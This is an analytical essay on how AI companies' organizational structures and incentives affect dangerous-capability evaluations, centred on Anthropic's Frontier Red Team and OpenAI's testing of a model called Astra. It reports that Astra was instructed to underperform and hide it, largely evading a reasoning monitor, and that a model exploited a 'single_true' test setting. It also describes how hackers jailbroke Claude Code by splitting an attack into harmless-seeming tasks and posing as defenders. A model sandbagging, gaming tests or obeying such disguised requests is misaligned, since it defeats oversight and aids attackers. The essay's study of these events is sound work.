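# When AI companies' evaluators also serve policy: organizational placement and the credibility of dangerous-capability testing

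## How a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and where bias can enter

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. They might measure whether a model could help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into well-defended computers on its own. The companies use the results to decide when to release a model and with what restrictions. They also use them in published reports, public warnings and talks with governments.

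The people who run these tests report to someone, and someone funds them and approves what they publish. These arrangements differ between companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the main testing team sat for years inside the policy division. A policy division deals with governments, lobbies and shapes public debate, so it has a stake in what the testers find. Does that stake change the tests, or what the public hears about them? Corporate internal auditors faced a similar question and answered it with a professional standard on reporting lines. AI companies have no such standard, although they now share a rough testing procedure.

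Most of the companies wrote down their testing procedures voluntarily, beginning in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that also tests models, covers twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will apply stricter safeguards. California law now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

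Self-interest can bias this procedure at three points: choosing the tests, framing the results, and deciding what to publish.

### Picking the threat and the test

A company first has to decide which harms to test for, and companies disagree. In METR's comparison, OpenAI covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind adds models that manipulate people and models that act against their developers' intentions. Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for untrustworthy AI systems in sensitive positions and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, which Anthropic tests and reports separately. The same hacking result can therefore cross a formal threshold at one company when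 another company has no such threshold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of outside evaluation.

The company then needs something measurable to stand in for the threat. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and nobody can test that directly without risking the harm itself. OpenAI therefore guessed that novices lack hands-on laboratory skill and the troubleshooting knowledge that people seldom write down, and it tests for those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, includes a test of 322 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio. Each question describes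 a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it chooses every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that score to 31% and used it as the threshold for the test, on which Astra scored 55.78%.

Astra's score above the threshold means that it answers written questions better than most virologists do. The further conclusion that it could help a novice produce a working pathogen depends on a guess by OpenAI's own staff about what the bottleneck is, though they may well have guessed right.

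They also decide when to retire a test. For Astra, OpenAI retired two biology tests, introduced three others and dropped three older cyber tests. Its reasons were good. Several tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. In another test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one would. Some versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". But a company could also retire a test because the results were awkward, and an outsider has little to go on except the company's explanation.

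### Drawing out the ability and reading the score

A model seldom shows everything it can do on the first try. Testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation, by rewording instructions, giving it software tools, training it further or removing its habit of refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound because a model may be able to do more than its tests show. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With better supporting software built by another team, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

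This matters for bias because a tester who wants a low, reassuring score can stop early without falsifying anything. A tester who wants a high score has to keep working until the model succeeds. The ability he finds is real, though drawing it out may have taken skill and money that few attackers have. Scores can also be too high. The AI Security Institute warns that this happens when testers refine their methods on the same tasks they later score, and it keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to attack.

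A newer difficulty is that a model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught under 11% of its deliberately poor answers, compared with nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. Even so, a low score from such a model is now weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

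Framing, the explanation and emphasis a company gives to a result, can determine which side of a threshold the result falls on. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. Either score could be reported honestly. OpenAI published both and relied on the higher one.

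Companies also differ over what to do with a high score on a weak test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a test of running online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. OpenAI also suspected saturation in two of the three biology tests on which Astra passed the threshold, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. Both choices are defensible. Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones, and OpenAI already had its High safeguards in place, so the precaution required little extra work. Still, the two companies responded to the same kind of defect in opposite ways. The AI Security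 Institute aims in the long term to fix in advance which results will count as crossing a threshold, which would leave much less to decide once the scores are known.

### From score to safeguards, report and briefing

Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated August 7, reported a preliminary result while Astra's cyber tests continued. The company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, replaced this with a firm finding that it was.

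Meanwhile, OpenAI's experts had set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system without giving it any hints. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to that release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold depends on the words "many" and "hardened", and it doesn't define either with a number. Calling Astra Critical was a reasonable reading of this evidence, but a company anxious to avoid the label could have emphasized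 Irregular's results and concluded that Astra had not yet reached the threshold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model labeled High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one labeled Critical needs them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders recommends whether the safeguards are adequate, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and they normally inform the board and a separate oversight trust afterwards. At both companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the business.

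The company then decides what to publish. OpenAI released a summary of its internal safeguards report and withheld details that could help attackers. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact passages for legal reasons, trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists. None of this is improper in itself. Selective disclosure here means publishing some results and withholding others in a way that changes what readers would conclude about the model. Withholding the name of a browser with an unpatched flaw would not change their conclusions, but reporting the one test a model passed and omitting the four it failed would.

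Officials hear about results too, sometimes early. OpenAI said in its August notice that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. Anthropic's policy ties testing to politics more directly. The company promises to draw up policy recommendations and share them with policymakers as part of its plan for models that could help create novel weapons, and it describes its recommendations for the whole industry as the "north star" of its public policy work. A test result can end up as an argument for a law, which gives testers and lobbyists reason to deal with each other even if they work in separate departments.

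### Which way the bias runs

Product teams want to release models, and a dangerous result can get in the way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates the disruption. After the preliminary finding, the company extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra used software tools. It estimated that such monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and many projects stood idle until they met new security rules. Testers who report to a product chief will feel pressure to avoid such disruption. Even without an order to find nothing, a short deadline, a small budget for elicitation or a habit of asking for one more check before reporting bad news to senior managers would be enough to bias their results.

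A policy arm can bias test results in either direction. It benefits from alarming results when it wants regulation, or wants lawmakers and journalists to take the company seriously, but it needs to show that everything is under control when the company is under attack, after an accident or in front of a hostile committee. Placing testers in the policy arm therefore ties their findings to what the company needs from governments at the time.

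Critics accuse AI companies of hype and of safety-washing. The hype critique is the charge that a company exaggerates its models' dangers to impress customers, investors or lawmakers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, mentions observers who saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, though the article itself found the company's split between a restricted and a public version reasonable. Safety-washing is the use of safety research or safety language to look more responsible than one's conduct warrants. A company can face both charges at once, because announcing a frightening result along with a list of precautions promotes both the model's power and the company's sense of responsibility. Neither charge proves that a finding is false, since a company can also profit from an accurate warning.

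### How much to believe a biased tester

How much an outsider should read into a warning depends on how readily the tester gives one. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a neutral tester reports danger for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so the tester gives 160 correct warnings and 80 false ones. A warning therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67% (160 of 240). The tester clears the other 760 models, of which 40 are dangerous, so an all-clear lowers the chance to about 5%.

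We can now replace this tester with one inclined to alarm, then with one inclined to reassure. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size.

| Tester | Reports danger when it is real | Reports danger when it is not | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Inclined to alarm | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
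| Inclined to reassure | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

A warning from the alarmist is weak evidence because he warns so often, but his all-clear is the strongest of the three testers'. If the reassuring tester reports danger, the danger is probably there, because he rarely reports any, but his all-clear still leaves the risk at more than half of what it was. A biased tester can therefore be useful, as long as outsiders know which way he leans and can correct for it.

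When the testers also serve a policy arm, outsiders may not know which way they lean. Suppose an outsider thinks the testers are equally likely to lean toward alarm or toward reassurance. A warning then raises the outsider's estimate of the chance of danger only to 46%, and an all-clear lowers it only to 8%. Both reports are less informative than a neutral tester's, even if the testers did careful work and leaned in neither direction, because the outsider cannot see this.

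All this assumes a single test, but companies run many and may report only a few. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model will set off at least one of them 40% of the time (one minus 0.95 to the tenth power). Suppose each test also catches real danger 80% of the time, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If the reader hears of one alarm and believes there was only one test, that estimate will rise to 80%. It should rise only to 38% if there were ten tests and the company would have announced an alarm from any of them. A company can also select reassuring results, since a dangerous model will pass at least one of the ten tests 89% of the time and the company could publish only that one. Tests of the same model tend to agree with each other, which makes these effects smaller in practice, but the reader still doesn't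 know how many results went unreported.

### Whether silence gives a company away

According to an argument from economics, hiding results should be pointless. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper of the same year, considered sellers who know how good their product is and buyers who do not. Suppose four companies have models that carry risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and each can prove its figure. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 25%, so the companies at 10% and 20% gain by publishing. Once they publish, customers know that any silent company is at 30% or 40% and assume 35%, which gives the company at 30% a reason to publish as well. Customers can then infer that the last silent company is at 40%. Economists call this unraveling. Because buyers treat silence as bad news, every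 seller except the worst discloses without being legally required to.

The argument needs strong conditions. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, it holds when antifraud law is strict enough to keep sellers truthful and disclosure costs them nothing. Industries often behave as if these conditions fail. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring Los Angeles County restaurants to display their hygiene grades. That opposition is hard to explain if every restaurant but the dirtiest had reason to display its grade anyway.

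The reply most relevant to AI testing came from Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, who showed in 1985 that unraveling fails when outsiders do not know whether the seller has any information to disclose. A company may be silent because the news is bad or because nobody ran the test. If the company in the neutral-tester example publishes every all-clear and withholds every warning, the effect of its silence depends on what the public knows. If the public knows that the test took place, silence amounts to a warning, and the chance of danger is 67%. If the public thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone ran the test, silence raises the chance of danger from 20% to just 29%.

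Dye's reply explains why a list of tests matters even without the scores. If a company commits to a set of tests in advance, outsiders can see when a result is missing, which they can't do if the company quietly changes its tests from one model to the next. OpenAI did something similar after the fact with the two biology tests it was retiring, reporting Astra's scores on them one last time and explaining why it was dropping them.

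The seller in these models always wants to look good, so buyers can infer that his silence hides bad news. Placing evaluators in a policy arm complicates this inference, because a policy arm that sometimes wants to raise alarm might withhold a reassuring result. If outsiders cannot tell which kind of result the company would rather withhold, they cannot infer from its silence whether the news was good or bad, even when they know it ran the test.

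## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team inside the policy division

Anthropic's main testing group is the Frontier Red Team. A red team probes a system for harmful uses or failures, and "frontier" refers to the most advanced models. Logan Graham helped found the team in 2022 and was still leading it in 2026. According to his curriculum vitae, before joining Anthropic he earned a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and then spent two years advising the British prime minister, during which he wrote the national AI strategy.

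Goldman (2025) profiled the team in the September 2025 Fortune article *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* and counted about 15 researchers, including three physicists and a bioengineering specialist. They worked in the policy division under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Anthropic's technical leaders oversaw its other safety and security teams, including the safeguards team, which works on getting Claude to recognize and refuse harmful requests. The corresponding testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also organizationally closer to research and technical security.

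The Frontier Red Team looked for three dangerous abilities: helping someone make biological weapons, hacking, and acting without human direction. It ran thousands of tests, and the results could lead to stricter safeguards under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The team also had explicit orders to publicize its findings. Graham told Goldman that he knew of no other team whose job was to find such risks quickly and tell the world about them.

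In August 2025 the team opened its own blog, called Red, and one of its researchers, Keane Lucas, spoke at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. His talk covered Claude's failures in hacking contests as well as its successes. Claude had beaten many of the human competitors, but it had also sometimes drifted into musings on the philosophy of security or made up the secret codes it was supposed to steal.

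### Why Anthropic put its testers under policy

Clark told Goldman that placing the team in his organization was a "very intentional decision". He said the team's purpose was to produce evidence for both the company's decisions and public debate. It makes some sense, then, to put the testers near the people who talk to outsiders, since results that stay inside a technical department may reach officials late or never. Graham similarly argued that the public needed to know about these risks, and he said the team had worked out which details were too sensitive to share.

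The placement also kept the testers away from the people who build and sell the models, and so from direct pressure by a product chief. Clark described the team's main purpose as "generating safety insights rather than product ones", although he also expected the work to lead to a much larger market for AI. The separation may not have been complete. In his CV, Graham describes his job as "evaluating and enhancing" the advanced capabilities of AI models. "Enhancing" could refer only to elicitation during tests, but it could also mean helping to improve the models, which would have given the team some stake in their success.

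Clark used the team's results in his work with the government. Anthropic had told the White House in official submissions that it expected "really powerful systems" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Clark told Goldman that this forecast came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running. He trusted those tests because they had never appeared on the internet, so no model could have learned the answers in training. That is a good reason to keep a test secret, but it also meant that outsiders could not check the scores. The White House was also receiving the forecast from the same division that ran the tests behind it.

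Some of the team's evidence was public. In Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, the team reported that in less than a year Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of a set of hacking puzzles to solving nearly all of them. The puzzles came from high school competitions, and the team wrote extra ones to make sure that Claude had not memorized the answers. On Cybench, another public set of hacking challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. These figures show a steep rise, but predicting a date for "really powerful systems" from them takes a good deal of extrapolation, and an outsider could not tell how much of that extrapolation rested on the secret tests.

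### The doubts of outside experts

Jen Weedon, who lectures at Columbia University and studies how to red-team AI systems, told Goldman that a red team's place in an organization shapes its incentives. She said Anthropic was treating catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory matters, as well as technical ones, by putting its Frontier Red Team under policy. She thought the arrangement probably gave the company leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". She gave no example of a test or result that the placement had distorted, and an outsider would have trouble finding one without seeing the unpublished results.

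The company did have a lot to gain. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defense technology executive, told Goldman that companies that build their strategy around safety and openness win credibility with regulators and help shape the rules, which affects who gets the most valuable government work. A week before the profile appeared, Anthropic (2025) announced an advisory council of former senators and former defense, intelligence and energy officials to help it find national security uses for its models. For national security customers, a report that Claude is good at hacking is both a warning and a reason to buy it.

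Recruitment may matter as much as placement. Graham called himself "AGI-pilled", meaning that he expects AI models to keep getting better, and said people who choose to join his team probably hold this view more strongly than most. Testers with that expectation are likely to look hard for dangerous abilities whichever division they report to. If the team tends toward alarm, moving it to the technical side might not change that.

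Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, doubted whether the company would act on bad news when doing so was expensive. He told Goldman that the test of its seriousness was whether it would let security concerns "raised by its policy team" override its commercial interests. He thought nobody could know yet, because the answer depended on who was running the company at the time. Lin, an informed outsider, was attributing warnings from the company's scientists to its policy team.

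### Two decisions that cost the company something

Anthropic had already acted on the team's findings at some disadvantage to itself. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. According to Goldman, the team's assessments led to that decision. The safeguards included tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and filters to block questions that could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. The filters take computing power to run and sometimes block a legitimate scientist's questions. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

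The other decision concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet. TIME (2026) reported that five members of the team were at a conference in California in February 2025 when they received the results of a controlled trial. These indicated that the model, which was about to be released, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five reviewed the data in a hotel room for hours but could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release for ten days, until it was certain.

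Anthropic then released the model under its ordinary safeguards. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's published tests showed that the model multiplied performance on bioweapons tasks by about 2.1, roughly the same as its predecessor. The final result was not alarming, although the first had been. A team determined to raise an alarm could have made more of the trial, so the episode is slight evidence against the suspicion that these testers exaggerate. A skeptic could reply that ten days is a short time to resolve a bioweapons scare when a launch is waiting. TIME published the story about a year later, after three days of interviews at Anthropic's headquarters, and Graham recalled the scare as an example of the challenges the company faces. The story reflects well on Anthropic, so the company had good reason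 to tell it.

Both decisions show that the team's findings could delay a launch or make it more expensive. They are weaker evidence about the effect of placing the team in the policy division. OpenAI, whose testers sit on the technical side, also applied its High safeguards to a model as a precaution when it doubted its own tests. Neither the delay nor the expense was large for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, which could also tell officials that it was the first to release a model under the stricter level.

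Lin's question got a partial answer less than six months after he asked it. In its original scaling policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development of a model if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME reported that the company dropped this commitment in late February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

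These were largely the same leaders who had been in charge when Lin spoke, so the commitment was dropped without the change of management he had worried about. In the same week, they refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government blacklisted the company for it. They were evidently willing to lose money over some principles. But that dispute was about how a customer could use the model, while the commitment they gave up restricted what the company itself could do if its safety measures fell short of what the testers found.

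### An evaluator as the company's witness

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. The House Homeland Security Committee then asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). The committee noted in its letter that the company's Threat Intelligence team had identified the operation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Graham, who ran a different team, testified in Amodei's place on December 17.

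House witnesses must disclose whom they represent, and Graham listed "Anthropic, PBC" on his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). His written statement, printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), opens by describing the company, including its rank as the fourth most valuable private company in the world. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's head of national security had testified to a Senate panel on competition with China. His statement (Chhabra, 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*) has almost the same opening, word for word. Companies routinely draft testimony this way, but the overlap does suggest that the same people worked on a tester's statement to Congress and a policy official's.

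Part of the statement came from Graham's own work. He wrote that his team had tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since late 2022. Two years before the hearing, models mostly could not complete basic hacking tasks. A year later they could do so reliably, and in 2025 they began to beat people in some head-to-head contests. He also acknowledged that in the spying campaign Claude had often made up its results, human operators still had to approve the key steps, and most of the break-ins failed.

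Graham then asked Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models before release under voluntary agreements. He also recommended "light-touch" rules that would make large developers disclose how they test for national security risks and what they find, and better channels for companies and government to share intelligence about attackers. These requests are close to his expertise, and someone who tests models for a living can reasonably have views on who else should test them. An office that tests Anthropic's models is also some check on Graham's own team. He said government testing had a commercial benefit too, because it let Anthropic launch its models faster and with more confidence.

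Finally, Graham asked for limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. If the United States relaxed its controls, he wrote, Chinese developers might produce models that matched American ones at hacking but had none of their safeguards, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming." The issue was politically contested, and at the same hearing a Democratic member attacked President Trump's recent decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell such chips to China. Anthropic had both a position and an interest in the dispute, because the Chinese developers were its competitors.

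The argument for chip controls may well be right, but the red team's tests do not establish it, because they measure what a given model can do. How much export controls slow Chinese developers, if at all, depends on supply chains, smuggling and industrial policy. A member of Congress could easily have given the recommendation the same weight as the test results, because the head of the testing team presented both in the same statement.

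The policy division is not to blame for all of this. Royal Hansen, a vice president of security engineering, testified for Google that day. He promoted Google's security tools and outlined its security framework, speaking for his employer as much as Graham did for his. Companies send technical staff to hearings because lawmakers trust them, whichever division they work in. At Anthropic, however, speaking to governments was part of the evaluators' regular work. Graham lists briefings to allied governments and "top global media" among his achievements.

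### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic separated its testers from its lobbyists when it announced the Anthropic Institute, an internal research organization that combined the Frontier Red Team with two other groups, one studying how people use AI and the other its effects on jobs and the economy. Clark became the institute's leader, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Lobbying stayed with a separate and growing Public Policy team under Sarah Heck, previously the company's head of external affairs, who had worked at the White House National Security Council. Her team's subjects include model safety, transparency and export controls, and Graham had testified on all three subjects three months earlier.

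The Frontier Red Team therefore still reported to Clark, who no longer oversaw the lobbyists. The team also still had instructions to publicize its work. Anthropic described the Institute's goal as telling the world what the company is learning about powerful AI, and it set out to hire analysts who would "broadcast our work to the world". The change formally removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since the person in charge of testing is no longer responsible for getting bills passed. But Clark had led public policy for more than five years and remained a founder of the company. Anthropic published no rules on how much the Institute and the policy division may consult each other before a result is released.

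Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute began with about 30 people and that Clark expected the number to double every year. The dispute with the Pentagon was putting at least hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at risk, but Clark told The Verge, a technology news site, that he had "no concerns" about funding long-term research. He said that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its spending on safety as "not a cost center but a profit center".

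A cost center is a department that spends money, and a profit center is one that earns it. Clark's claim is plausible. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety-first approach won over big business* (2025) reported that the company's focus on safety had given corporate buyers some assurance that its models were less risky than competitors'. The argument also protects the testers, because a company seldom cuts a department it believes makes money. But if their value lies in the trust they earn from customers, a finding that destroys trust makes them less valuable, and a chief executive who accepted Clark's reasoning would have grounds to want less of that kind of work.

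Testing also needs computing power. Clark told Field that Anthropic allocates it week by week according to "what seems most important", and that the company had not reserved a precise share for the Institute. Only pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, had its own resources. Clark did not expect conflicts, but testing had no such protection. A team that loses a week of computing power just before a launch may have to stop trying to draw out an ability before it has finished, and the published score would not show that it had stopped early.

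Field then asked what would happen if the Institute found something that made Anthropic look bad. Clark replied that the company's founders had "similar values" about public disclosure and that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to pursue aims besides profit. He added that he and Amodei had talked the week before and agreed that openness mattered even when it caused public relations problems. Clark may have been sincere, but he was describing the intentions of a few people. He did not mention a rule that would let a researcher publish over an executive's objection, or a person outside management who could settle the dispute.

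Several basic facts about the new arrangement are not public:

- **Who runs the threshold tests.** The Frontier Red Team ran them in 2025 and probably still does. Anthropic's announcement mentions only that the team stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of their abilities. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes tests under the scaling policy for newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "our" process. The formal decision lies elsewhere in any case, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report.
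- **Who approves what the Institute publishes.** Anthropic has promised that the Institute will report "candidly". It has not named the person who can stop or change a report.
- **Whom the Institute answers to.** Clark leads it, but Anthropic has not said who sets its budget or whether it can go to the board without going through Amodei. The board is itself unusual. As Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points out in a critical opinion piece, four trustees elect most of its members, and one of the four runs a national security think tank. A trust like that could protect the testers from commercial pressure if they had a direct line to it, and no such line is public.

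### What the company asked lawmakers for

How a policy division might bias testing depends on what it wants from governments. In 2025 Anthropic's policy division wanted disclosure rules, and the company supported SB 53, California's law on disclosing capability thresholds. Clark, the head of the testers, told Field that he had spent more of his attention that year on policy matters such as SB 53 than on AI research and other subjects he cared about. Some of this policy work concerned legislation on how companies should report their tests.

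In 2026 Anthropic's proposals became more ambitious. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company published an Advanced AI Framework that proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on October 16.

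The draft bill would give test results legal weight, within narrow limits. Stanciuc (2026) summarized its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident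 reporting.

Many safety advocates were furious. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, objected that Anthropic's version set no standards for evaluators, let them certify themselves, and made a dangerous model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

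*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard before allowing it. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law, conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them, and promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, countered that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He added that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside it, and he thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

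Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model was over the threshold. A government with the same evidence could not have used the draft's power to block the model, because the draft required a danger to be foreseeable and imminent, not just impossible to rule out. Some of this difference is reasonable, since blocking a model is a much harsher step than adding filters to it. But the draft left the government little power to act on the kind of uncertain result that dangerous-capability tests usually produce.

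By October the testers and the lobbyists had separate chiefs, so the draft bill is not evidence of how the old placement affected the tests. It is some evidence of which way a policy division leans. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win heavy regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Someone who believed him would have discounted the company's warnings and expected its lobbyists to seek the strictest bill they could get, but the loudest complaint about the leaked draft was that it was too weak.

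## Alarming findings and the charges of hype and safety-washing

A general charge of fearmongering, like the one Sacks made, is hard to test because a critic can call any warning self-serving. Specific announcements are easier to test. Outsiders could check some of the factual claims in Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese spying campaign and in its April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the general public because of its hacking ability.

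### The espionage report

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real misuse of Claude, wrote *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The team belonged to the Safeguards organization, on the technical side of the company rather than in the policy division. It reported that in September 2025 a group it labeled GTG-1002 attacked roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

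The hackers had built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When an operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Operators approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack.

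Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a public summary, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

Whether 80 to 90% is a fair figure depends on what counts as work. In one stage, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Measured by time, the human share of that stage was 14% at most (10 minutes out of 70), but this leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the Threat Intelligence team, said that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, and he described it as "not fully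 automatic or fully agentic".

Klein described a few skilled hackers who did the work of ten. The company's headline fit the same facts but was more frightening, because it described an attack that AI had carried out almost alone.

### What security researchers could not check

Most of the criticism concerned missing evidence. A report of this kind normally includes indicators of compromise, which are traces such as domain names, internet addresses and file fingerprints that let an organization check whether the same attackers have been in its systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques in it. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted the report with two from the month before. In one, the security firm Volexity published such traces for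 another suspected Chinese group that used language models. In the other, OpenAI matched its attackers' behavior to a standard catalog of hacking techniques.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable Claude's output was. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

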